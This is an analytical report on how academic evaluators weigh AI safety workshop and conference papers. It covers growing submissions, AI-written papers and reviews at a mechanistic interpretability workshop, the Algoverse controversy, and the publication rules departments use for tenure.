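The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, an unusually large sum for a workshop. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about such risks or with strategies to reduce them. The second kind was partly a way to get machine learning researchers to think about a subject most of them ignored. An evaluator who finds an award from this workshop on a CV should check which kind it was, because a technically modest paper could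 in principle have won the second kind with a good discussion of risk.

By 2024, mechanistic interpretability, a branch of safety research, had its own workshop at ICML. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), an announcement to alignment researchers, called the event "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". The workshop offered $1,750 in prizes. According to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the second edition, at NeurIPS in December 2025, drew more than 600 people.

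Submissions grew even faster than the audience. The workshop received 143 papers in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to a 2026 analysis by that year's program chairs, Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee. The last increase took only seven months. In 2026 the workshop received almost as many papers as FAccT.

Single-author papers account for over a quarter of this growth. They rose from about 13 in 2024 (about 9% of submissions) to nearly 200 in 2026 (24%). The share of submissions whose first author was also first author of another submission rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six.

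Reviewing this many papers is hard for volunteers organising a one-day meeting. If the workshop had followed NeurIPS's guidance of three reviews per paper and no more than three papers per reviewer, it would have needed one reviewer for each of the 742 papers left after the chairs removed the worst submissions. That is about a hundred more reviewers than FAccT had in 2026.

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee removed 59 papers before review. One automated screen flagged abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated, and another checked every bibliography for invented references. One of the chairs then looked at each flagged paper and rejected it only if its abstract was incomprehensible or its references were egregiously fabricated. Using AI to write a paper was not grounds for rejection on its own. Many of the abstracts that passed this stage were still bad. The chairs, who are specialists in the subject,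 reported often reading an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

The conference centre had room for roughly 200 of the workshop's posters. Area chairs judged that more papers than that were good enough, so the organisers created a virtual tier instead of rejecting papers for lack of space. There were in-person places for about a quarter of submissions, which is close to the main track's acceptance rate, but the virtual tier had no fixed limit. Because authors in both tiers can write "accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop" on their CVs, the virtual tier made that line less informative.

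### What the text detector found

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee also ran every submission and every review through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram splits a document into chunks and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. The chairs flagged chunks above 0.75 and scored each paper by its percentage of flagged chunks.

They took this method from the chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), who had tested the detector, Pangram, before using it to reject papers. None of 159 FAccT papers from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, scored 50% or more. All ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write scored 100%. The chairs also had a language model edit passages from ten human-written papers. Pangram flagged passages that the model had written itself, but not those it had only proofread or lightly copyedited. It missed the model's text when the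 model had completed up to 20% of a human passage.

These results are encouraging, but several of the tests used only ten samples. The scores also depend heavily on chunk size. With chunks of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the track's submissions scored 100%, but with chunks of about 100 words, only 2.2% did. A score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word, because the detector can flag a large chunk when only part of it is AI-generated. The detector also measures only writing style, not whether a person had the idea or ran the experiments, so a careful researcher who gets a lot of AI help with written English may score higher than a careless one who writes without it.

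At the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, the papers reviewers liked best were mostly written by people. Over 90% of spotlight papers, which the organisers singled out as especially good, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-generated. AI scores rose steadily from the spotlights through the lower tiers to the rejected papers, and heavily AI-generated papers were accepted much less often. Single-author papers, and papers by people with several first-author submissions, also had higher AI scores than average.

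This is some evidence that the reviewers could still tell good papers from bad ones, although they may have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot even when the research was sound. The high scores of the papers removed before review are even weaker evidence, because the chairs had used Pangram to find some of those papers.

The reviews are more worrying. In 2024 almost every review appeared to be human-written. In 2026 half had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. The chairs also compared reviews of the same paper, using 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. The recommendations in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average.

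The paired comparison rules out the possibility that the AI-written reviews went to better papers. But twenty-four is a small number, and these averages can't show whether chatbots give higher scores to AI-written papers in particular or to all papers. In either case, a weak paper had a better chance if its reviewers used AI to write their reviews.

The main conference has similar problems. The position-paper chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for breaking the track's rules on AI writing, and asked for evidence of compliance on another 123. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) discusses an independent analysis that found references made up by a language model in at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers, about 1% of those accepted that year. Main-track acceptance is much better evidence of quality than workshop acceptance, but it doesn't guarantee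 that anyone checked the references.

### Algoverse and the 89 NeurIPS papers

In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Kevin Zhu, a recent Berkeley graduate who claimed to have published 113 AI papers that year (summarised in Landymore, *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*). Of these, 89 were due to be presented at NeurIPS that week. Zhu runs Algoverse, a company that mentors high school and college students in AI research. Students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course and are expected to submit work to AI conferences during it. Many of them were co-authors on Zhu's papers.

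Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said that Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to so many. He suspected that AI had produced all of the work. When asked whether AI had written the papers, Zhu neither confirmed nor denied it, but said that the teams used standard tools and sometimes used language models to copyedit or improve clarity.

Almost certainly, few or none of the 89 NeurIPS papers credited to one person were main-track papers, because that many in one year would be remarkable even for a large university department. On October 27, Algoverse (2025) published a list whose headline announced 60 unique papers at NeurIPS, and it listed every paper under a workshop. The list has 63 entries in 24 workshops but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear under two workshops each. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown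 of the later total of 89, but NeurIPS had already announced its main-track decisions by late October, so the papers added after that were very probably workshop papers too.

Algoverse (2024) announced that six teams had been "accepted to various NeurIPS 2024 Workshops". The company's 2025 announcement instead said that papers had been "accepted to NeurIPS 2025", called NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field, and described its publications as groundbreaking. A parent or an admissions officer could easily take these for main-track papers.

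Algoverse's home page invites another bad comparison. It reports that 15 of 22 teams (68%) got a paper accepted in autumn 2024 and 14 of 20 (70%) in the following round, and sets these results beside acceptance rates of 30 to 50% that it gives for established research institutions at top conferences. But 68 to 70% is about what one would expect at a workshop. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 65% of submissions in 2024, and a team that tries two workshops has better odds of getting into at least one.

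Zhu later defended the company in an online discussion, writing that the tuition pays for mentoring, advice and computing power. Zhu also wrote that the programme gives a start to students who can't get into a university lab, and that some receive financial aid. Algoverse also runs a free AI safety fellowship with philanthropic funding, and much of the research in the paid programme is related to safety. Zhu called the *Guardian*'s narrative misleading and the company's papers "a rounding error" in the growth of the field. According to Zhu, reviewers had held the papers to the same standard as everyone else's, and Zhu would be happy to see workshops and conferences raise that standard.

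The rounding-error claim is true of NeurIPS as a whole, whose main track received about 21,600 papers that year, but it is less convincing for a single workshop. Algoverse had eight papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2025, which would be 2.5% of that workshop's submissions. Zhu's other point is stronger. As far as anyone has shown, the students went through ordinary review, and two of the eight papers were spotlights. If the papers were as bad as Farid thought, the workshops deserve as much criticism as the company.

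The company counted 230 student authors on its 60 papers, or about four per paper, and a student with one workshop paper isn't claiming anything extraordinary. But an evaluator should doubt how much Zhu can have contributed to 113 papers, and would have the same reason for doubt if all of them had appeared in the main track.

### What an evaluator can infer

Acceptance at a workshop raises the odds that a paper is good by less than acceptance at a main track, mostly because workshops reject few papers. Suppose that half of all submissions are good. A workshop accepts 90% of the good papers and 50% of the weak ones, or 70% overall. A main track accepts 50% of the good papers and 10% of the weak ones, or 30% overall. These numbers are invented, but the two overall acceptance rates are close to real ones.

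Good papers make up 50% of submissions to the workshop, 64% of the papers it accepts and 17% of those it rejects. They make up 83% of the papers the main track accepts. A workshop rejection would therefore be quite informative, but candidates don't list rejections on their CVs.

A workshop paper still shows that a student finished a project, wrote it up and took it to people who work on the same problem. That may be what a doctoral admissions committee most wants to know about an applicant. It is much less useful for judging an assistant professor, who is expected to have finished many projects.

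A spotlight or a prize is considerably more informative than acceptance alone. In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop gave cash prizes to three papers and honourable mentions to two, out of 143 submissions (3.5%). That is far more selective than main-track acceptance, and the organisers included several well-known researchers in the field. But a small committee chose from a small pool, and the call for papers gave no separate criteria for the prizes. A workshop prize is best treated as a recommendation from a few specialists, which can matter a lot if the evaluator knows who they were.

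The meaning of a spotlight also depends on the year. The 2024 edition refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, so its prizes went to work that had not yet passed that kind of review. The 2026 edition welcomed papers from the ICML main track, so a 2026 spotlight may have gone to a paper that had already passed a more demanding review. In that case, the main-track acceptance matters more on a CV.

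Selection by two workshops is also better evidence of a paper's quality than selection by one. One of Algoverse's two spotlight papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, on models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, was also chosen for a talk at a different NeurIPS workshop. That agreement between organisers is a good reason not to dismiss a paper because of the company behind it.

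Candidates can help committees by stating exactly what was accepted. MCML (2025), a machine learning research centre in Munich, announced that it had 51 papers at NeurIPS 2025, 38 in the main track and 13 in workshops. Candidates could make the same distinction on their CVs and add the workshop's name, its acceptance rate if the organisers published it, and whether the paper was a spotlight, an in-person poster or a virtual poster. NeurIPS could supply many of the missing rates, because it requires returning workshops to state in their proposals how many papers they received and accepted last time.

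### Proposed remedies

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee think that researchers should be free to use AI but should know what is in any paper that carries their name and be able to defend it. To encourage this, they suggest that workshops publish every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names once double-blind review is over, as ICLR already does. They also raise the possibility of publishing the results of automated checks, such as AI-text scores and warnings about invented references, so that people who repeatedly submit careless work get a reputation for it.

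Publishing rejections under authors' names would help hiring committees see how many attempts lay behind a list of acceptances, but it would mainly hurt beginners. Workshops exist partly so that people can show unfinished work without much risk, and a student might not submit a first paper if a rejection would stay online under their name. Publishing a score from an AI-text detector would be even worse, because readers would probably treat it as proof of misconduct despite the detector's limits.

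Other venues penalize authors for misusing AI. The NeurIPS position-paper track and ACL reject papers without review for breaking their rules on AI writing or for containing hallucinated citations, and arXiv temporarily bans authors who post unchecked output from a language model. In less clear cases, the NeurIPS position-paper chairs also let authors appeal with the paper's version history, which had to show that they had worked out the substance before AI edited the text. This is fairer than relying on a detector score alone, but a workshop with 801 submissions would struggle to find enough people to read the histories.

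Limits on submissions need less judgement. Single-author submissions to TMLR, a machine learning journal, grew thirteenfold in a year, so the journal gave each author an annual submission budget. Each paper uses part of every co-author's budget, and the part is smaller when there are more authors. A researcher can submit two papers a year if all are single-author, or nine if all have nine authors. Active reviewers and editors get twice the budget.

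A limit like this might have stopped the person with six first-author submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, depending on how many co-authors the papers had. It would have had little effect on Algoverse if each workshop had set its own limit, because the company's papers were spread over 24 workshops and no workshop on its list had more than eight. NeurIPS would have to apply one limit to the combined submissions to all its workshops. That probably wouldn't be hard, since it already requires every workshop that takes papers to manage them on OpenReview.

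## What promotion criteria and evaluators say

Departments decide how much a conference or workshop acceptance counts. Many write down what they expect, so that an assistant professor knows what to aim for and a dean from another field can understand a promotion case. These criteria are good evidence of what a department has agreed to count, but weaker evidence of how its members vote, because most criteria leave a lot to the faculty's judgement and the votes are confidential.

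### How many papers, and in which venues

UC San Diego's *Halicioğlu Data Science Institute (HDSI) Merit & Promotion Review Standards* (2025) set yearly publication expectations by research area. In machine learning, where the institute treats conferences as the primary venue, it expects about 2.5 high-quality conference papers a year. In databases, it expects 1.5 because database conferences usually expect a fully working system. In "data and society", it expects about two publications a year and treats journals as the primary venue, although "select conferences are increasingly relevant".

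SaTML papers would mostly belong under machine learning, while most FAccT and AIES papers fit "data and society" better. The institute doesn't name the select conferences. FAccT is an obvious guess, but the institute's norm in FAccT's area is a journal article, so a sceptical colleague could still ask FAccT authors why they hadn't written one.

The institute judges each paper by the norms of its venue, whatever the author's discipline, so a machine learning professor can't assume that colleagues will judge an AIES paper as a machine learning paper. For people who work in several areas, the institute takes a weighted average of the expectations. Someone who splits their time equally between machine learning and "data and society" would need about 2.25 publications a year, or 13 to 14 over six years, compared with 15 for someone who works only on machine learning. That difference is small,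 so it matters much more for this person whether colleagues accept FAccT as one of the select conferences.

The institute says these numbers are guidelines, and that meeting them is neither necessary nor sufficient for promotion. It weighs the quality of a venue against the length and type of the publication and the candidate's own contribution, so a four-page workshop paper would presumably be at a disadvantage. For tenure, it also wants evidence, partly from external letters, that the candidate has led at least one coherent and influential research programme.

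Under the University of North Texas' *Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion to Associate Professor* (2025), every tenure candidate in the data science department should have a total of at least ten refereed papers in high-quality journals and conferences, with five as first or corresponding author. The committee can make exceptions for candidates who have published in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The rule doesn't mention workshops.

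The candidate also has to document the quality of each venue, for example with its ranking, its acceptance rate or the indexes that cover it. A FAccT author can do this easily by citing the program chairs' reports and ACM's digital library, but it is harder for a SaTML author because SaTML has no published acceptance rate.

The computer science school at the University of Washington sets no numerical requirement for promotion. Under its *Allen School Criteria for Promotion* (2026), "the very strongest senior researchers" in the candidate's branch of the field should think highly of the work and be able to speak confidently about its impact. How much a venue counts toward promotion then depends almost entirely on what the letter writers think of it.

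How much a venue counts also depends on which branch the school thinks the candidate belongs to. An interpretability researcher clearly works in machine learning, whose leaders know NeurIPS well and may have spoken at its workshops. A researcher who audits welfare algorithms could belong to machine learning, human-computer interaction or public policy, and leaders in those fields might disagree about whether FAccT is a strong venue. In the Allen School's tenure criteria, workshops appear only under service, where organising one is an example of how an assistant professor can take part in the research community.

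Small colleges expect less. Lafayette College's *Scholarship Requirements* (2023) for computer science call for an average of one peer-reviewed journal or conference paper a year. Whitman College's *Computer Science Scholarship Guidelines* (2016) require peer-reviewed publications "of substance" but give no number. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs has the most detailed rules. Its *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020) require 10 or 15 publications, depending on the rating the candidate wants, and count some of them twice.

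| Department | Papers expected | Total over six years |
|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego, machine learning | about 2.5 a year | about 15 |
| UC San Diego, data and society | about 2 a year | about 12 |
| University of North Texas, data science | at least 10 for tenure | 10 |
| University of Colorado Colorado Springs, computer science | 10 or 15 for tenure, some counting double | 10 or 15 |
| Lafayette College, computer science | 1 a year | 6 |
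| Whitman College, computer science | no number | – |
| University of Washington, computer science | no number | – |

These departments name hardly any conferences in their research standards for tenure, so the absence of FAccT, AIES and SaTML isn't a sign that they think little of the three. A list of approved venues would soon be out of date, and faculty in different areas would probably argue over it. But an assistant professor at any of these departments can't tell from the criteria alone whether a FAccT paper counts as much as a NeurIPS paper.

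### Workshop papers at two colleges

Of these departments, only Whitman uses the word "non-archival" in its standards. It applies the term to posters, short talks, demonstrations and similar contributions for which a conference publishes at most a proposal or an abstract. The department estimates that conferences accept around 50% of these, compared with 35% or less of full papers at competitive conferences. It values non-archival contributions but considers them "neither necessary nor sufficient" for tenure.

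Whitman treats such work as evidence of progress before the peer-reviewed paper comes out. On that view, a poster counts most while the project is unfinished and adds little once the full paper is on the CV. Work that undergraduates lead or present is a partial exception, because the department especially values it.

Whitman treats workshops separately because they "vary dramatically". Some are highly competitive conferences with archival proceedings, and others are working sessions with lighter review that may publish nothing. The department asks authors to explain which kind they attended. The guidelines are ten years old, but they describe the difference between a typical ACL workshop and a typical NeurIPS workshop better than most newer criteria do.

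Lafayette ranks workshop papers more explicitly. Its top tier includes peer-reviewed journal and conference papers, external grants and book chapters. It lists workshop papers among the "additional activities" that can show scholarly promise, along with invited talks, public datasets and work not yet submitted. A candidate with six workshop papers and no conference papers would not meet the normal expectation.

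The same list includes posters at conferences that review full papers. Most NeurIPS main-track papers are presented as posters, and they appear in the proceedings like any other paper. Lafayette's introduction says that many conferences now accept full papers for poster presentation, so the department probably means to count these as conference publications. But the college's promotion committee also uses the document, and a member from another field could read the list literally and put a NeurIPS paper in the lower tier. Candidates can prevent this by leaving the word "poster" off the CV entry.

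Both colleges could also question whether some safety research is computer science. Lafayette wants a candidate's main topic to be a recognisable subfield of the discipline, and encourages people with interdisciplinary work to ask the department how it fits. Whitman values but doesn't require publications in related areas, and gives "ethical problems" and "organizational policies" as examples. It could easily put an AIES paper on the duties of AI developers in this optional category. The candidate could reply that Whitman gives equal value to papers in other disciplines' venues if they draw on the author's expertise in computer science and went through suitable review. That argument would work well for a paper that measures how a model behaves, but less well for a purely philosophical one.

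### A tenure formula that counts workshop papers

Colorado Springs is unusual because its formula lets readers calculate how much each kind of paper is worth. The 2020 version was still in use in February 2023, when the University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Annual Merit/Salary Setting Process* (2023) linked to it. Its publication formula is the same as the one in the university's *Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure Document for the Department of Computer Science* (2019).

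The department rates a candidate's research, teaching and service separately as below expectations, meritorious or excellent. Tenure requires a rating of at least meritorious in all three and excellent in either research or teaching. The publication part of the research rating depends on two definitions.

A paper counts as a refereed publication if it received several formal written reviews before acceptance and the committee doesn't consider its publisher predatory. The candidate has to put the reviews in the file.

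A significant publication can be a journal, conference, workshop or other paper, and it has to pass one of two tests:

- It is a refereed paper in a venue that is either among Google Scholar's top 20 in a subcategory of engineering and computer science or has a Google Scholar h-index of at least 20.
- It has at least 30 citations on Google Scholar, leaving out the authors' citations of their own work.

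For "meritorious", a candidate needs 10 refereed publications, at least two of them significant. Each significant publication after the second counts as two. For "excellent", the candidate needs 15, at least three significant, and each significant one after the third counts as two. The candidate or one of their students must also be first author on at least five of the papers.

Suppose a safety researcher comes up for tenure with one NeurIPS paper, two FAccT papers and eight papers from workshops without proceedings. If FAccT meets the venue score and two of the workshop papers each have between 30 and 59 citations by other people, the candidate has five significant publications. The other six workshop papers count only if the committee accepts them as refereed publications.

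| | Toward 10 for "meritorious" | Toward 15 for "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Five significant papers | 2 + (3 × 2) = 8 | 3 + (2 × 2) = 7 |
| Six other workshop papers, if they count | 6 | 6 |
| Total if they count | 14 | 13 |
| Total if they don't count | 8 | 7 |

The candidate falls short of "excellent" either way, but whether they reach "meritorious" depends on what counts as a "publication". A very strict committee might also exclude the two well-cited workshop papers, because a paper must count as a publication before it can count as a significant one. That would reduce the totals to 4 and 3.

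There is a reasonable argument for counting the six papers. The definition is mainly about review, and NeurIPS asks its workshops to get three reviews per paper. The department also lists workshop papers among those that can be significant, so whoever wrote the rules must have considered at least some of them publications. But the definition refers to reviews before "acceptance and publication", and a workshop without proceedings doesn't publish anything. The department may have had in mind workshops with proceedings, like those in computational linguistics.

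The generous reading could also give credit for the same project twice if the researcher later turns a workshop paper into a conference paper. A sensible compromise would be to count a workshop paper only when the CV lists no fuller version. The department lets candidates ask for a faculty vote on whether a publisher is predatory before they submit a paper. Anyone planning to rely on workshop papers would do well to ask for a similar ruling years before the tenure case.

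NeurIPS and FAccT papers count equally under the formula. One more of either would add two to each of this candidate's totals, while an uncited workshop paper would add one or nothing. Another FAccT paper would raise the total from 8 to 10 on the strict reading, enough for "meritorious" without any argument about workshops. On the generous reading, it would raise the total from 13 to 15, enough for "excellent" if the candidate also met the first-author rule.

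Citations can matter more than the venue. On the strict reading, a workshop paper counts for nothing until it has 30 citations, and then counts as two publications. The department may also count every 30 citations as one more ordinary paper, so a workshop paper with 300 could count as about ten. The citation test applies to "any paper", which read literally includes an unreviewed preprint. The test favours researchers in fast-growing areas such as language models, where 30 citations probably come more easily than in most of computer science.

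Publications are only a third of the research rating. The candidate also needs generally positive external letters and outside funding. A "meritorious" rating requires either $150,000 in funding or one significant grant. A grant is significant if it is competitively reviewed, the candidate leads it, and the candidate's share is at least $150,000. An "excellent" rating requires $300,000 in funding and one significant grant. A researcher with 14 publications and no funding would normally fail, although papers that transform a field can make up for some of the missing funding.

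The department also describes its criteria as "sufficient but not necessary" and lets strength in one category make up for a minor shortfall in another. Thirteen publications out of 15 looks like a minor shortfall. Eight out of 10 might also be one if the candidate had plenty of funding and strong letters, but 7 out of 15 clearly isn't.

With only a "meritorious" rating in research, the candidate would have to be excellent in teaching to get tenure. A department at the University of Colorado's Boulder campus has the same rule, and its *Information Science Department Procedures, Policies and Criteria for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2017) warns that tenure for excellence in teaching is rare on that campus. Colorado Springs may be different, but a candidate who chose workshops over conferences because 10 publications were enough would be taking a considerable risk.

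The definition of a significant paper also affects annual raises. Under the 2023 pay policy, a professor with a normal research load meets expectations by publishing one paper and submitting two, and exceeds them by publishing two and submitting three. Each level also has its own funding targets. Because a significant paper counts as two, one FAccT paper would satisfy the publishing requirement for the higher level. Each professor also chooses a colleague in their area to write a yearly letter on the significance of their research, so a safety researcher can get an explanation of FAccT or a workshop on file before the tenure review.

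### Information, law and policy schools

Information schools employ computer scientists alongside social scientists, lawyers and librarians, so their criteria have to accommodate different publishing habits. This makes them a better fit for FAccT and AIES authors than most computer science departments, though they don't automatically count conference papers as equal to journal articles.

Under the University of Washington's *Faculty Promotion Criteria & Guidelines* (2022), candidates at the information school state which field or fields they want to be judged in, which venues those fields use, and how their own publications compare. A FAccT author can therefore propose FAccT's own field as the standard, though they still have to persuade the external reviewers. The Allen School's criteria don't offer this option.

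The school judges senior researchers' work largely by citations and other signs of impact. For junior researchers, it most often relies on the quality of the journals, proceedings and presses where they publish, because most of their papers are too recent to have collected many citations. The people with the most to gain from a workshop's quick feedback are therefore the ones whom evaluators judge most by venue. The school also accepts other evidence, including effects on policy and law, which might help someone whose AIES paper influenced a regulator.

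The school is suspicious of candidates who publish a lot just before tenure. It checks whether late papers follow naturally from earlier work or were meant to raise the publication count. Workshop papers could easily arouse this suspicion because they can be accepted about a month after submission.

At Boulder, the department's evaluation committee must report on a conference's prestige, selectivity, paper length and review process, and on whether people in the field consider its papers "journal-equivalent". For FAccT, the committee could give the acceptance rate and describe the review process, with its three reviewers and revision round. It would be harder to say whether the field considers FAccT papers journal-equivalent, because a computer scientist and a sociologist in the same department may disagree.

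A dean is likely to trust the committee's account more than the candidate's, since the candidate benefits if FAccT looks good. The Boulder arrangement is therefore better for researchers who publish in unfamiliar venues, as long as someone on the committee knows those venues.

Conference papers have a lesser role at the University of Arizona's information school. Its standards, *Promotion of Tenure Track and Tenured Faculty* (2024), let candidates use refereed conference papers in addition to journal articles to show quality and impact. Candidates also explain how their choice of venues increases their influence. A FAccT paper would help there, but someone with only FAccT papers would be in a much weaker position than at Boulder or Washington.

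FAccT's abstract-only option is the clearest sign of how law and policy schools value conference papers. FAccT's organisers evidently expect some law schools to give more weight to a law review article. But the organisers don't evaluate professors, and a policy school that rewards influence on government might judge the same work differently.

### Ranked lists of venues

Some institutions use a list of conferences instead of judging each one. CSRankings' *FAQ* explains that the site ranks computer science departments by their presence at the most prestigious venues. The University of Central Florida's *CS Rankings Incentive Program* rewards graduate students for publishing at the conferences that CSRankings counts, partly to strengthen the department's "brand". Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* is a longer list that marks the CSRankings conferences with a star.

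Other lists give grades or points. Jagiellonian University's *konferencje punktowane*, a Polish list of scored conferences, gives 200 points to CCS, a large security conference; 140 to CSCW, a conference on how people work together with computers; and 20 to one satellite workshop on software testing. An author would need ten papers at that workshop to match one at CCS.

A conference's grade can change for reasons that have little to do with its papers. The ICORE ranking grades conferences from A* down to C. CORE's *2026 rankings updates* reports that 34 venues had to undergo review in the 2026 round and that six didn't submit the required material. ICORE moved four of those from A to B based on limited data. It also leaves out any conference that publishes fewer than ten full research papers a year. Gigante (2026) points out in *Conference Rankings, Transparency, and Community* that a venue's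 rank can have large consequences for people's careers. The subject had become pressing for researchers in formal methods, the mathematical study of whether software is correct, after ICORE lowered one of their conferences, FoSSaCS, from A to B.

These lists matter most to researchers at universities that tie money or promotion to them. These researchers would benefit from looking up FAccT, AIES and SaTML in the current edition before deciding where to submit, and from keeping a copy of the entry. Scores change, so Colorado Springs asks candidates to record a venue's score in the year they submit or publish the paper.

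### What evaluators recommend

The Computing Research Association's 2025 guidance, by Amato and colleagues, is the closest thing to a common statement by people who hire and promote computer scientists. Its eleven authors include professors from ten universities and a researcher from Microsoft. They consider the quality of a venue "useful, but not definitive" because reviewers at a prestigious conference have already checked a paper's claims and judged them important enough to accept. An evaluator can therefore start by presuming that the paper is significant, although that presumption is sometimes wrong.

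This reasoning suggests that it is fair to ask for more evidence of a workshop paper's quality, because acceptance alone is weaker evidence. Candidates could provide citations, widely used software or a letter from someone who has read the paper. In its computer science criteria, American University similarly distinguishes evidence about an individual article, such as citations, expert opinions, reviews and press coverage, from evidence about the venue, such as acceptance rates and prestige ratings. It warns that all of these need context. A workshop paper with strong evidence about the article itself may well deserve more credit than a forgotten main-track paper.

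Amato and colleagues also worry about padding. They think that evaluators count publications partly because nobody has time to read a large body of work, and that this may have encouraged plagiarism, trivial papers and papers written largely by AI. A researcher can combine preprints with dubious publications to build a record that looks impressive. They don't accuse workshops of this, but the large number of submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop gives committees a reason to be careful with long lists of workshop papers. Amato and colleagues propose that evaluators read a few representative papers closely, which would favor a candidate with one excellent workshop paper over one with twenty mediocre ones.

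Amato and colleagues' advice on interdisciplinary researchers applies to many people in AI safety. Universities often want a candidate to be prominent in one discipline, but Amato and colleagues point out that someone who works across several may have a moderate reputation in each. A researcher known at FAccT, SaTML and NeurIPS could fit this description. They recommend that the department document how it will judge a candidate by the standards of the candidate's field when that field's norms differ a lot from the department's guidelines. They also suggest stating who contributed what, since interdisciplinary projects often involve large teams.

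Letters are another problem for safety researchers. Amato and colleagues strongly recommend that universities accept some letters from researchers in industry and government laboratories, whom they consider more than qualified to assess research. Much alignment research happens at AI companies, so the person who best understands a candidate's workshop paper may well work at one. The University of Washington's information school asks for letters from faculty at peer institutions, which would exclude that person if taken literally. Boulder has looser rules and asks for letters from professional colleagues outside the university.

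The guidance also reports that 33% of new assistant professors in computing in 2024 had done a postdoc, a temporary research job after the doctorate, up from 15% in 2018. The share hired straight from their doctorates fell from 38% to 30%. Amato and colleagues attribute the change partly to tight budgets and to programmes that created more postdoc positions. Applicants who have done a postdoc have had more time to turn early workshop papers into full conference papers, so hiring committees may now be less forgiving of applicants whose workshop papers were never developed further.

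European computer scientists give similar advice about conferences. Informatics Europe's *Report on Informatics Research Evaluation* (2024), a draft by an association of European departments and laboratories, describes highly selective conferences as a distinctive feature of the field and argues that journals are not necessarily more prestigious. This helps FAccT and SaTML authors whose deans prefer journals, but it does little for workshop authors because the argument depends on conferences being selective.

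Whitman's guidelines cite older evidence for the same preference, a national survey published by the National Academy in 1994 in which many experimental computer scientists preferred conferences as the way to have the most intellectual impact. The survey predates all of the safety venues and compared conferences only with journals, so it does not cover workshops. Swarthmore College's criteria recognise conferences as the typical premier venue but note that subfields differ in where and how much they publish.

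Welsh's view from the Harvard hiring committee is that workshops deserve a little weight at most. This is consistent with Lafayette's lower tier and Whitman's "neither necessary nor sufficient". Colorado Springs, where a well-cited workshop paper can equal a NeurIPS paper, is probably the exception.

Committees may vote very differently from what official advice recommends. Amato and colleagues describe how evaluators ought to behave, and their repeated warnings against counting papers suggest that many committees do count them. People who volunteer advice also have a reason to sound fairer than they are, since few professors would publicly admit that they skip every paper from a conference they don't know. Nearly all of these criteria would allow a professor who thinks FAccT is not real computer science to find the candidate's impact insufficient in a confidential vote.

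## What researchers' later jobs show

Hiring committees vote in confidence, but most researchers make their jobs public. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), Miserocchi, Noray and Wu linked about 150,000 computer science authors to their job histories. They mainly studied how technology firms draw researchers away from universities, but they also estimated how much one acceptance at ICLR changes an author's chance of getting a tenure-track job. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for FAccT, AIES, SaTML or any workshop.

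The papers came from 89 conferences that CSRankings uses, and the job histories came from online professional profiles, which people write themselves. Three years after finishing a PhD in 2005, 26% of authors had tenure-track jobs and about 5% worked for one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). For those who finished in 2020, the shares were 15% and 11%.

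Each additional AI conference paper published before finishing a PhD was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of a first job at one of the six firms. It was also associated with a slightly lower chance of a tenure-track first job, though that estimate is not clearly different from zero. The average chance of a tenure-track job was 13%, and each paper at other computer science conferences was associated with a chance 0.2 percentage points higher.

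The profiles record the jobs people took, not the ones they were offered, and people with many AI papers had good offers from industry. The profiles therefore don't show that universities don't care about NeurIPS papers. Among researchers working at companies outside the six, those who published an AI paper in a given year were about half a percentage point more likely to move to academia the next year. This is a fairly large difference, since only 1.7% of the whole group made that move in an average year.

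### Accepted and rejected authors at ICLR

People who publish more also differ in ability, ambition and the help they get, so these correlations can't show how a publication affects a career. Miserocchi and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect by using ICLR's public record of rejected papers and their reviews. They studied people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and had not worked for any of the six firms the year before. ICLR accepted the submissions of 5,826 of these authors and rejected those of 11,963.

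The most common review score a paper received averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones, on a scale up to 10 where 6 means a marginal acceptance. To make the groups comparable, Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled accepted ones. A rejected author with an estimated 80% chance of acceptance, based on reviews and background, would get a weight of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), while one with a 20% chance would get 0.25. After weighting, the groups had the same average age, education, job history, team size, and most common and lowest review scores.

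They then compared how the two groups' jobs changed over time. If the share working at the six firms rose by 10 percentage points among accepted authors and by 6 among the weighted rejected authors, the estimated effect of acceptance would be 4 points.

This method needs two assumptions. The first is that, without ICLR's decision, accepted authors and similar rejected authors would have had parallel careers. That assumption fails if accepted authors had some advantage missing from the data, such as a well-connected adviser or a paper that was better than its scores suggested. The second possibility is a real concern because accepted papers had a higher mean score even after weighting (6.5 against 6.2), and area chairs read more than the scores. The weighted groups had similar employment at the six firms in the three years before ICLR, but this is weak support because the weights used those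 same years of job history.

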